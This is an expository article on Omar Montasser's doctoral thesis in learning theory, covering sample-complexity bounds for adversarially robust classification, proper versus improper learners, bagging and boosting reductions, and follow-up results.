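# Omar Montasser's doctoral thesis on the theory of adversarially robust learning

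## What the thesis asks and how robustness is measured

Omar Montasser completed his doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, in May 2023 at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, with Nathan Srebro as adviser. It belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learning procedure needs to produce a rule that works well on new ones. Montasser studies a harder version of this problem, in which an adversary may alter the new examples before the rule classifies them. Eight of the eleven chapters present results, based on nine papers that Montasser wrote with co-authors between 2019 and 2023, most often Srebro and Steve Hanneke. The earliest paper won the best student paper award at COLT 2019, a leading conference on learning theory. Montasser is now an assistant professor at Yale.

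Adversarial examples are inputs altered to cause a mistake. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely noticeable change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Other researchers later got a similar effect by putting small stickers on real traffic signs.

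Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of the heuristic ones, according to Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They credit adversarial training (training on altered versions of the data) with the greatest practical success so far. That success is partial. Montasser's thesis quotes best robust accuracies of about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% and 62.12% for the top models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, where the adversary may shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Without an adversary, the best ordinary model gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right. A leaderboard score also measures accuracy against only a fixed set of attacks, so a better attack could lower it. Montasser instead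 seeks a proof that the learned predictor will err on no more than an agreed share of inputs, whatever the adversary does within agreed limits.

### The learning problem

A predictor is a function that assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1, to every possible input. Hanneke and Shaeiri give an example in which the inputs are medical images and the label indicates whether the image shows a certain abnormality. Before seeing any data, one fixes a class H of predictors, such as all neural networks of one architecture. The learner has to do about as well as the best predictor in H.

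The perturbation set U specifies, for each input x, the set U(x) of altered versions that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, U(x) usually contains every version in which each pixel changes by at most some small amount. Montasser requires only that U(x) never be empty. It does not have to be defined by a distance, so it could also contain rotated copies of a photograph or respellings of an e-mail.

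Labelled examples (x, y) come independently from an unknown distribution D. The robust risk of a predictor h is then

R_U(h) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

A predictor that correctly labels 999 of the 1,000 permitted versions of an image still fails on that image, because the adversary will choose the one it mislabels. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

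Nobody can compute this quantity while D is unknown, so the natural move is to count robust errors on the m training examples. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) means choosing the h in H for which

(1/m) × the number of training examples (x, y) such that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)

is smallest. Adversarial training is the practical approximation. As Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, describe it, practitioners replace the error count with a smooth substitute and look for the worst perturbation by a gradient search, since exact minimization is out of reach for networks. The theory grants the learner the exact version, which makes any failure of RERM more telling: one could not blame it on a poor search.

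Given an error ε and a failure probability δ, a learning rule succeeds with m training examples if, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over those examples, it outputs a predictor whose robust risk is at most ε above that of the best member of H. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some rule succeeds. This is the agnostic setting, which assumes nothing about how good the best member of H is. In the realizable setting, some member of H has robust risk zero, and the learner must achieve robust risk at most ε. In both settings, the same m must work for all distributions, and H is robustly learnable with respect to U if such an m exists for every ε and δ. The main question the thesis left open was how fast m must grow with the complexity of H. Two proofs from August and September 2026 settled it.

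A proper learner must output a member of H, as RERM does. An improper learner may output any function, such as a majority vote of several members of H, but it must still perform as well as the best single member.

### An example on a line

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true label is −1 below 0 and +1 from 0 upward, and the adversary may move each input by up to 0.1. The true rule has ordinary error 0. But the adversary can move the input 0.05, whose label is +1, to −0.03, where the true rule predicts −1. This counts as an error because robust risk compares the prediction with the label of the original input. The same can happen to every input within 0.1 of the boundary. Those inputs cover a length of 0.2 out of 2, so the true rule has robust risk 0.1.

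No other predictor does better, however complicated. Each x between 0 and 0.2 can be paired with x − 0.2, which has the opposite label. The adversary can move both points to their midpoint, where a predictor gives only one answer, so every predictor fails on at least one point in each pair. Every predictor therefore fails on at least half of the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, so it fails with probability at least 0.1.

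The realizable assumption is therefore much stronger here than in ordinary learning. H must contain a perfect rule, and the data must also have a gap. In the example, the true rule would have robust risk 0 if no input fell within 0.1 of zero. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) states the general condition geometrically: when the positive inputs and the negative inputs are each expanded by the adversary's radius, the two regions must not meet. If they do meet, only the agnostic guarantee remains, which in the example is a robust risk of at most 0.1 + ε.

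Gourdeau and colleagues consider this a drawback of the definition and give a more extreme example. Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the label is the parity of some of those bits. Flipping one of the relevant bits always flips the label, so the true rule has robust risk 1. They prefer to compare h(z) with the true label of z, which gives the true rule a robust risk of 0. But a learner then needs the correct labels of altered inputs, which the training data do not contain. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that, under their definition, only trivial classes can be learned from a reasonable number of examples for all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Montasser's definition suits cases where the alteration should not matter, like faint noise on a photograph. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) also recommends it for problems with a strong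 margin, meaning that the two kinds of input lie well apart.

The model has other limits. It allows only two labels, whereas Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, also treat several labels and numerical predictions. It also assumes clean training data and an adversary that acts only at test time, when it may alter every example but only within U. Poisoned training data is studied in a separate line of research, where the adversary can typically corrupt a small fraction of the examples in any way it likes. (A late chapter of the thesis does allow altered training data, and another drops U altogether.) The guarantees cover the worst distribution, so they may be pessimistic for a particular one.

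### Why fitting the training data looked safe

In ordinary learning, the classical answer to when data suffice depends on the VC dimension of H, written d and named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For example, d = 1 for the rules on the line that answer −1 below some cut-off and +1 from there upward. These rules can give a single point either label, but given two points, they can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1. For rules that split n-dimensional space with a flat boundary, d = n + 1.

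The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of inputs and predictors. It is the largest number of predictors in H for which the inputs, taken one at a time, produce every possible pattern of answers. It matters when a learner lets several predictors vote, because the result then depends on which combinations of right and wrong votes an input can produce. Each dimension bounds the other, and in particular d* is always below 2^(d+1). To see why, suppose d* were at least 2^k. Then we could label 2^k predictors with the strings of k bits and find, for each position in the string, an input on which every predictor answers with its own bit at that position. Those k inputs receive all 2^k labelings, so d is at least k, which is a contradiction when k = d + 1. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, notes that some classes attain the maximum, 2^(d+1)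 − 1, but that the two dimensions are equal for flat boundaries and polynomially related for networks of threshold units.

The classical argument starts with one predictor fixed in advance. Its error rate on a large sample is close to its true error rate, just as the share of heads in many tosses is close to the coin's bias. But a learner picks its predictor after looking at the data, and among many candidates some may fit by luck. Uniform convergence rules this out because it means that, with high probability, training error and true error are within ε of each other for all members of H at once. The predictor with the lowest training error then has true error at most 2ε above the best in H. Finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence, because on m points a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (em/d)^d different labelings (e ≈ 2.718), which for large m is a vanishing share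 of the 2^m possible ones. Choosing the predictor in H with the lowest training error is therefore enough, and this rule is proper.

The argument extends to robust error if we replace each h in H with the function that maps an example (x, y) to 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and to 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust loss class. The robust risk of h is the average value of its function, so uniform convergence now depends on the VC dimension v of this class instead of d. If v is finite, RERM succeeds with on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Cullina and colleagues proved a bound of this form, with an extra logarithm, in 2018.

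The important question is then how much larger v can be than d. For the cut-off rules on the line, both are 1, because the adversary's freedom to move an input by 0.1 only shifts the point at which a cut-off starts to cause an error. Cullina and colleagues showed that v and d are also equal for flat boundaries in n dimensions. Both are n + 1 when the adversary may move inputs within a ball of any of the usual norms.

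A general bound also holds when each input has at most k perturbations. Attias and colleagues first proved a bound on the sample size that grows like k log k, and later improved the dependence to log k. Montasser reproduces the proof of the better bound. Together, m examples have at most mk perturbations, and the labels a predictor h gives to these points determine on which examples it makes a robust error. The number of patterns of robust errors is therefore at most the number of labelings of the mk points, which is at most about (emk/d)^d, where d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. If the robust loss class realizes all 2^m patterns, then 2^m is at most this number, so m is at most of order d log k. A thousand perturbations per input thus multiply the bound on the VC dimension by about ten.

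A construction by Cullina and colleagues shows that the logarithm is necessary. The inputs are the points of an n-dimensional grid of integers, and each predictor in H labels one special point +1 and all others −1. No predictor labels two points +1, so d = 1. The adversary may change every coordinate by at most 1. Suppose there are n examples with label −1, where the i-th has −1 in its i-th coordinate and 1 in all the rest, and the special point has only zeros and ones as coordinates. The adversary can reach the special point from the i-th example exactly when that point has a zero in position i. The 2^n choices of special point therefore produce all 2^n patterns of robust errors, so v is at least n although d is 1. Every input has k = 3^n perturbations, so v grows in proportion to log k.

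For an infinite perturbation set, such as a ball around each point of ordinary space, the bound d log k is infinite and therefore uninformative. Not all classes behave as well as flat boundaries do. Montasser builds classes with d = 1 for which v is arbitrarily large, and even one for which uniform convergence fails. This removes the reason for trusting RERM on such a class, but it does not prove that learning is impossible there, because uniform convergence is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Montasser goes on to show this with a class on which RERM can fail but which an improper rule learns.

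## Why one robustly trained predictor can fail and a vote of several succeeds

Montasser shows that for some classes, even when d = 1, a learner has no way to find a good member of H, through uniform convergence or otherwise. The example comes from his 2019 paper with Hanneke and Srebro, and its smallest interesting case needs only six inputs.

### Six inputs that defeat every proper learner

In one example, six inputs all have true label +1 and are far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. H contains one predictor for each of the 15 pairs of these inputs. That predictor outputs −1 at a single point in the perturbation set of each input in its pair and +1 everywhere else, so it makes a robust error on exactly those two inputs. No two predictors output −1 at the same point.

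This class has VC dimension 1. To label two points in all four ways, H would have to contain a predictor that outputs −1 at both. But then no other predictor in H would output −1 at either point, so none could output −1 at just one of them.

Now suppose the distribution is uniform over four of the six inputs, and the learner sees two examples without knowing which four inputs are in use. The predictor whose errors fall on the two unused inputs has robust risk 0, so the problem is realizable. If the two examples differ, six predictors fit both perfectly, perturbations included. One of the six has robust risk 0, four have 1/4 and one has 1/2, but the learner can't tell from the data which is which. Averaged over the possible distributions, its robust risk is 1/4 whichever of the six it picks. Picking a predictor that errs on one of the examples does no better, and if the two examples coincide,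 the lowest possible average is 3/10. Every proper learner, RERM included, therefore has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on at least one of the 15 distributions.

The same argument works with 3m inputs, a distribution on 2m of them, m training examples, and predictors that each err on m inputs. Because robust risk never exceeds 1, an average of 1/4 means that it exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser then combines the classes for all values of m into one. Each class gets its own inputs, and its predictors are wrong on all the other classes' inputs. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1. For every sample size m and every proper learner, there is a distribution on which some member of the class has robust risk 0 but the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

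The adversary in this construction is a standard one that moves inputs within a ball of fixed radius, but the predictors are unusual because many of their mistakes occur at isolated points. Montasser leaves open whether the same failure occurs with classes people use, such as the networks of a particular architecture. The bad distribution changes with m. On any one of these distributions, enough data would reveal all 2m inputs and RERM would succeed, but no single sample size works for all of them.

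A majority vote of any three distinct predictors from the six-input class answers +1 everywhere, because at most one of them answers −1 at any point. The vote therefore makes no robust error on any of the six inputs, although each voter errs on two. The vote is improper, because no member of H answers +1 everywhere. Running RERM three times on the same data may return the same predictor each time, so a general method has to produce predictors that err in different places.

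### The improper learner in the thesis

Montasser's thesis gives such a method for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. In the realizable setting it needs on the order of

(1/ε) × [ d·d*·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ) ]

training examples. The learner begins by running RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is proportional to d. This gives a large but finite pool of predictors.

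Next, the learner collects every perturbed version of every training example, each with the original label. The collection may be infinite, but many of its points are interchangeable because the same predictors in the pool label them correctly, so the learner keeps one point for each pattern of right and wrong answers. The dual VC dimension limits the number of patterns to about (e²m/d)^(d·d*).

The learner then applies boosting, a classical method for combining mediocre predictors into an accurate vote. It gives every kept point a weight, finds a predictor in the pool with weighted error below 1/3, shifts weight towards the points that predictor got wrong, and repeats. The pool always contains such a predictor. For any weighting, ordinary learning theory guarantees a set of at most n kept points such that every member of H that is right on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of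 these points is a perturbation of some training example, and RERM on those examples returns a predictor that is right on all their perturbations, including these points. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen predictors are right on any given perturbation of any training example.

That vote may include many predictors, so the learner keeps only a random sample of about d* of them. Such a sample can change the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every point at once. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller vote is still right everywhere on the training data. This is uniform convergence with the roles of points and predictors exchanged. The predictors are now the sample, so d* determines how many are enough.

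A perfect score on the training data was weak evidence in the six-input example, but it is stronger evidence here because a small part of the data determines the whole vote. Each voter is trained on n examples, so all the voters can be rebuilt from s examples, where s is of order d·d*. Once we fix which s examples these are, the other m − s act as fresh test data. A vote with robust risk above ε has a perfect score on them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−s). There are at most m^s ways to choose the s examples, so the probability that any such vote has a perfect score is at most m^s(1 − ε)^(m−s), which becomes tiny as m grows. This sample compression argument doesn't apply to a single RERM run on all m examples, because no examples are left to test on.

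The guarantee can require many training examples. For d = 10, the dual dimension d* can reach 2,047, so the product d·d* in the sample bound is about 20,000, compared with 10 for ordinary learning (ignoring constants and logarithms). For flat boundaries in space, where the two dimensions are equal, the product would be 100. Computation is a bigger obstacle. The learner makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM, which is 10^30 for m = 1,000 examples and d = 10, and the boosting step needs time and memory of order m^(d·d*). Montasser acknowledges that the rule might not be practical, but it proves that finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning when the learner may output a predictor outside H.

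The thesis extends the result to the agnostic setting, where the learner uses RERM to find the largest subset of the training data that some member of H fits robustly, then boosts on that subset. The number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Bagging needs few examples but sometimes many calls

In the closing chapter of the thesis, Montasser asks whether a learner that can only call RERM could succeed using a number of examples and a number of calls that are each polynomial in d. Since adversarial training already approximates RERM, such a learner could use existing training methods unchanged. Montasser suggests bagging as a candidate, which would run RERM on many random resamples of the data and take a majority vote of the resulting predictors.

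In August 2026 Montasser proved that bagging works in the realizable setting with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This sample size no longer depends on the dual dimension, which improves the old bound exponentially in the worst case. The algorithm calls RERM on the order of d* + log(1/δ) times. For each call it picks a random t between a quarter of the sample size and one less than the full size, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs RERM on them. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the previous one to finish.

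An adversary can defeat a single predictor by finding a perturbation of x that fools it, but to defeat a vote it needs one perturbation that fools at least half the voters. Montasser uses this difference in his proof. He considers a huge number of RERM predictors, each trained on its own fresh sample of n examples, and for each input x defines φ(x) as the perturbation that fools the largest share of them. Because φ(x) depends on the distribution but not on any one sample, an error at φ(x) is an ordinary error at a point fixed in advance. VC theory bounds the average rate of such errors by about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, so for most inputs even the worst perturbation fools only a small share of the predictors.

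A real learner has only one sample, so it resamples from it instead of drawing fresh samples. Montasser controls the difference by leaving out one example at a time and testing the vote on it. The dual dimension matters only in the last step, where a vote over about d* randomly chosen resamples replaces the vote over all possible ones. The older learner has the same thinning step, but here it affects the number of calls rather than the number of examples.

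Montasser also proved that the number of calls cannot be reduced in general. For every d, there are classes with the largest possible dual dimension, d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, on which any learner limited to d* − 1 calls can fail. On some realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why. Suppose two oracle calls have returned the predictors f and g. The inputs include a point a where f outputs −1 and every other predictor outputs +1, and a point b where g outputs +1 and every other predictor outputs −1. Since f outputs −1 at both points and g outputs +1 at both, someone who has only f and g cannot tell a from b, although the perfect predictor gives them opposite labels. Any third predictor would label both correctly. The full construction places such pairs at random positions, so that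 their location provides no information about the labels, and uses so many predictors that the oracle is unlikely to return the perfect one.

The answer to the thesis's question is therefore yes for the number of examples but no for the number of calls to RERM. The negative answer applies to worst-case classes and to learners that know H only through RERM. When d* is polynomial in d, as it is for flat boundaries and for networks of threshold units, bagging achieves both aims. Ordinary learning needs even fewer calls. Montasser cites recent work in which a majority vote of three predictors, each with the lowest training error on its own part of the data, reaches the best possible rate.

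When each input has at most k perturbations, bagging also removes the factor log k from the bound for RERM. Montasser's thesis shows that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid that factor.

### A counting proof of the optimal rate

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same sample size in work published in September 2026. Their version, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the rest. The exact form takes a majority vote of the predictors trained on all 2^m subsets of the m examples. There are far too many subsets to compute this, but a random selection of them can be used instead.

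In the realizable setting, for each example i, the proof takes a vote among all the predictors trained without i. Let q be the number of examples for which this vote is wrong at some perturbation z_i of x_i. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q is at most 60d, whatever m is.

For each of these q examples, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a predictor that is wrong at z_i. Those make up at least a quarter of all subsets. Averaged over all subsets, the predictor is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the points z_i, so at least 1/16 of the subsets produce a predictor that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.

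There are not many ways to be wrong. Because H has VC dimension d, its members produce at most about (eq/d)^d different patterns of error on the q points. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But RERM fits its training examples robustly, so a predictor that is wrong at z_i cannot have had example i in its training data. All the subsets behind this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

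2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

A vote trained on all but one of m examples therefore errs on the remaining one with average probability at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring the expected robust risk down to 0.1. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because the proof uses only one perturbation per example. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ rather than on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such votes on the first t examples for many values of t and combine them by majority vote.

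They also settle the agnostic setting. Montasser's bagging result carries over to it with an extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove it by choosing the share of votes needed for a positive answer on separate data, instead of fixing it at one half. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are then enough. More precisely, if the best member of H has robust risk R*, the learner's robust risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

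√( R*(d + log(1/δ))/m ) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

If R* is close to zero, the second term dominates and the excess shrinks like 1/m. These rates are all optimal up to constants, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can change nothing, and matching lower bounds are known for it.

In the worst case over distributions, then, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, it may still need many more. Montasser cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) on data from two round Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, where a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least on the order of √p/log p.

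It is also unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. The counting proof requires RERM to fit its training examples and their perturbations perfectly, while adversarial training only approximates this. Practitioners also see robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training data while robust performance on new data gets worse. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would help with robust overfitting.

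### When one predictor is enough

Montasser's other closing question is which conditions on H and U are necessary and sufficient for proper robust learning. For a single call to RERM, the condition is that the robust loss class has finite VC dimension. But that dimension is hard to compute for a given class and adversary, and a different proper rule might succeed where RERM fails.

Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it is enough for H to have a finite projection number. This is the smallest p ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of predictors from H (repeats allowed), some member of H matches the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of the collection disagrees with it. A proper learner can then train RERM on subsamples as before and output a member of H that matches the vote wherever the vote is nearly unanimous. In the realizable setting, this takes on the order of (p·d·log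 p + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

For the six-input class, the projection number is 15. When all 15 predictors vote, at most one disagrees at any point, so a smaller p would require a member of H that answers +1 everywhere, and H has none. With 3m inputs, the projection number is at least the number of predictors. For the combined class it is infinite, as it must be for any class that no proper learner can robustly learn.

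For some adversaries, proper learning is possible without a finite projection number. If U(x) contains only x, for example, proper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension. A full answer to Montasser's question therefore has to involve U as well as H.

Proper learning can also fail when the goal is slightly relaxed. In tolerant learning, the adversary may move an input by a distance r, but the learner's risk is compared only with the best robust risk in H against a somewhat larger distance. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 result by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner that fully proper learning can still be impossible in this setting when d = 1, although "almost proper" learners succeed with a number of examples nearly linear in d. A tolerant variant of RERM works for bounded perturbation regions in ordinary space, under additional geometric conditions.

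## Making an existing learner robust

Bagging and the thesis's earlier vote both call RERM, which must fit every perturbation of its training examples. Most learning software fits only the examples it receives. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) asked whether a wrapper could turn such software into a robust learner just by choosing its training data. Chapter 6 of the thesis gives their answer. Chapter 5 starts from a better learner, which is accurate on unaltered inputs but robust on only a small share of them.

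### A wrapper around an ordinary learner

Suppose the wrapper is given the perturbation set, each input has at most k perturbations, and some member of H has robust risk zero. On any distribution that some member of H labels perfectly, the ordinary learner need only return a predictor with error at most 1/3, with probability at least 2/3. It may be improper, as long as the predictors it can return form a class with finite VC dimension d. The dual VC dimension of that class is d*.

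The simplest approach, calling the learner once on inflated data, does not guarantee a robust predictor. Inflated data contain every perturbation of every training example, each with the example's original label. A predictor can have a low error rate on these data and still be wrong on one perturbation of every example.

The wrapper uses boosting instead. An inner procedure takes a small set of training examples, inflates it, and boosts the ordinary learner on the resulting points. It needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. As in the thesis's earlier vote, about d* randomly selected predictors are enough to classify every point correctly by majority vote. The inner procedure therefore replaces RERM using an ordinary learner, although its vote may lie outside H.

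An outer loop runs boosting again on the whole training set, using the inner procedure as its learner. In each round it draws about d·d*·log d* perturbed points, replaces each with the training example it came from, and passes those examples to the inner procedure. The replacement is needed because the compression argument requires a few training examples to determine the final vote, and perturbed points are not training examples.

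Up to a logarithmic factor, the wrapper needs on the order of

(1/ε) × [ d·d*²·log²d* + log(1/δ) ]

training examples and (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ) calls to the learner. The number of examples does not depend on k, unlike in the first bound of Attias and colleagues, whose method also needed a number of calls that grew like k log²k.

Montasser points out in the 2026 bagging paper that the earlier reductions all implement RERM, so bagging can replace the outer loop. The votes of the inner procedure form a class with VC dimension of order d·d*·log d*. Substituting this for d in the bagging bound improves the earlier bound on the number of examples by a factor of about d*·log d*. Bagging also leaves only one factor of log k in the number of calls, because it runs the inner procedure about d*·log d* times regardless of k.

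For images, even the logarithm of k is large. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may shift by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, each can take up to 17 values. That makes k about 10^3,780. Its natural logarithm is about 8,700, and the number of calls grows with the square of that, which is about 76 million before constants. Worse, the wrapper lists every perturbation, so its running time and memory grow in proportion to k. The thesis suggests replacing the list with a procedure that samples perturbations according to their boosting weights, but such a procedure will not always be efficient. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and colleagues on a problem that is easy to learn without robustness but, under plausible assumptions about computational hardness, intractable to learn robustly.

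### Why the number of calls must grow with k

No wrapper can avoid the logarithm of k altogether. For every sufficiently large k, Montasser and colleagues construct a perturbation set on which any wrapper can be forced to make at least

log k / log(2/ε)

calls, where ε is the error that the ordinary learner is allowed. This holds unless the training set has more than k⁹/8 examples. The learner in the construction is proper and the class has VC dimension 1, so restricting the wrapper to simple learners would not help.

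This learner has a list of predictors that are all correct on unaltered inputs. The first is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of the perturbations, and each later one is wrong on only a fraction ε/2 of those the previous one got wrong. The mistakes are placed at random. For any distribution the wrapper submits, the learner returns the first predictor on the list with error at most ε.

Since the wrapper has no information about where the remaining mistakes are, its distribution puts an average weight of at most ε/2 on the mistakes of the next predictor. With probability at least 1/2, that predictor's error is therefore at most ε, and the learner need not go further down the list. This has a positive probability of happening on every call, which proves that a bad class exists. Each call leaves a fraction ε/2 of the mistakes, so removing them all takes about log k / log(2/ε) calls. Until then, each unseen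 input has a perturbation whose label the wrapper can only guess, and the wrapper's expected robust risk is at least 1/4. With ε = 0.02 and as many perturbations as in the CIFAR-10 example, the bound is about 1,900 calls.

### When no member of the class is perfect

The ordinary learner's guarantee covers only data that some member of H fits perfectly. In the agnostic setting, there may be no member that fits all the inflated data, and the learner could then fail to reach the error of 1/3 that boosting requires. The thesis therefore assumes a stronger oracle here, ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the member of H with the lowest error on any weighted data.

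Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, studied this setting because of patch attacks, in which the adversary covers part of an image with a pattern of its choice. There are far too many patterns to list, but PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang and colleagues, avoids the need to by blanking out two blocks of the image at a time. If a predictor is right for every pair of blocks, PatchCleanser can use it to classify the image correctly whatever the patch. The learner then has to handle only the pairs of blocks, whose number is polynomial in the size of the image. Xiang and colleagues trained their predictor by running ERM on images with blocks blanked out.

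ERM on inflated data can fail badly when no predictor is perfect. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with cut-off rules on a line. Take 100 positive and 100 negative examples, each with 100 perturbations. All 100 perturbations of one negative example lie at zero, as does one perturbation from each of 99 positive examples. The other points are easy to classify. Labeling zero as −1 causes 99 errors on the inflated data and labeling it +1 causes 100, so ERM selects −1. But those 99 errors fall on 99 different examples, so the robust error is 49.5%. Labeling zero as +1 would get only one example wrong, for a robust error of 0.5%.

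An algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015 fixes this problem. It gives every training example the same total weight and divides that weight among the example's perturbations. After each call to ERM, it raises the weight of the perturbations that the new predictor got wrong, then rescales to keep each example's total the same. In the example on the line, the 99 positive perturbations at zero start with a combined weight of 0.99, against 1 for the negative ones. After ERM has misclassified them once or a few times, their weight exceeds 1 and ERM switches to the better rule. The negative perturbations cannot outweigh them again, because a predictor that gets one of the negative perturbations wrong gets them all wrong, and rescaling then cancels the increase.

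After 32·ln k/ε² rounds, the majority vote has robust risk at most 2·R* + ε, where R* is the best robust risk in H. The factor of 2 arises because the vote fails on an example only if the worst perturbation fools at least half of the predictors. The algorithm bounds the average share of predictors fooled, so the proportion of examples on which the vote fails is at most twice that average.

If R* is 5% and ε is 10%, the algorithm guarantees an error of at most 20%, whereas the RERM-based learners would guarantee at most 15%. With k = 1,000, the algorithm makes about 22,000 calls to ERM. The number of training examples also grows with (ln k)²/ε⁴, and the thesis leaves open whether the dependence on k can be removed. Montasser's 2026 agnostic bound doesn't contain k, but it requires RERM, so it doesn't settle the question for ERM.

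### Boosting a learner that is robust on few inputs

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) presents β-RoBoost, an algorithm that, in the realizable setting, can boost an accurate learner from being robust on, say, 10% of inputs to being robust on 90%. Here β is the share of inputs on which the original learner is robust.

The algorithm trains a predictor h₁. Given an altered input z, it considers every original input that the adversary could have turned into z. If h₁ gives all of them the same label, the algorithm answers with that label. Otherwise, h₁ abstains. The true original x is always among the candidates, so any answer is the one h₁ would give on x. The adversary can therefore make h₁ abstain, but h₁ answers wrongly only if it was already wrong on x.

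The algorithm then draws new examples, keeps only those on which the adversary can make h₁ abstain, and trains h₂ on them. It trains h₃ on examples on which the adversary can make both h₁ and h₂ abstain, and so on. The final predictor is a cascade that returns the answer of the first predictor that doesn't abstain.

If each predictor has ordinary error at most a on the examples left for it, then after T rounds the cascade has robust risk at most

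a/β + (1 − β)^T.

Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the previously unprotected inputs without protection, so at most (1 − β)^T of all inputs are still unprotected after T rounds. The first term adds up the ordinary errors over these shrinking sets of inputs. For β = 10% and a target risk of 10%, the algorithm makes about 30 calls and requires an ordinary error of at most 0.5% in each. The bound is then 5% + 4.2%, or about 9.2%.

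The method uses a lot of data because later rounds discard most of the examples they draw. In this example, the guarantee allows for 1,200 times as many examples as a single call needs. Most of them can be unlabeled if the learner tolerates a few wrong labels, since a first predictor with low ordinary error can label them. The requirement on ordinary error can also be relaxed. Blum and colleagues use the cascade only to reach a robust risk of 1/3, which takes 18 calls with an ordinary error of at most 1.7%, and then use classical boosting to lower the risk further. They leave open whether the permitted ordinary error has to shrink with β.

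### Why the starting learner needs twice the radius

h₁ answers on every perturbation of x only if it gives the same label to every input that shares a perturbation with x. If the adversary can move inputs by a distance r, these are the inputs within 2r of x. The starting learner therefore has to be robust at radius 2r, though only on a share β of inputs.

Blum and colleagues prove that this requirement excludes no robustly learnable problem. From any learner with robust risk ε below 1/4 at radius r, they construct one that is robust at radius 2r on a share (1 − ε)/2 of inputs and has ordinary error at most 2ε. The construction enlarges the region of one label. Suppose that all inputs on a line lie more than 0.1 from zero, with positive ones on the right, and the adversary can move them by 0.1. A cut-off at zero is then robust at 0.1, but not at 0.2 for inputs near the gap. Moving the cut-off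 to −0.1 makes every positive input robust at 0.2 and still labels the unaltered negative inputs correctly. The construction enlarges the region of the more common label, so it makes about half of the inputs robust at the larger radius.

Robustness at the original radius is enough if the learner has it on more than half of the inputs, because classical boosting can then treat the learner as one with robust error below one half. If the learner has it on half of the inputs or fewer, it may not be enough. The counterexample of Blum and colleagues uses infinitely many pairs of a positive and a negative input, and the two inputs in each pair share one perturbation. Every member of H labels the unaltered inputs correctly, and H contains every possible labeling of the shared points. Realizability then means that only one input from each pair can occur.

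A learner that labels the shared points by coin flips has no ordinary error and is robust on half of the inputs on average, even without any data. But the sample contains no information about the pairs missing from it, so no learner can guarantee a robust risk below one half. The coin flips also never make the learner robust to the larger set, because that would require the same label for both inputs in a pair.

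The current RobustBench leaders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are robust on more than half of the images. But this does not show that classical boosting would work on them, because boosting needs the same performance on every reweighted version of the data, including one made up of the hardest images. β-RoBoost has a similar requirement for the examples left after each round. Neither method makes progress if every network fails on the same images.

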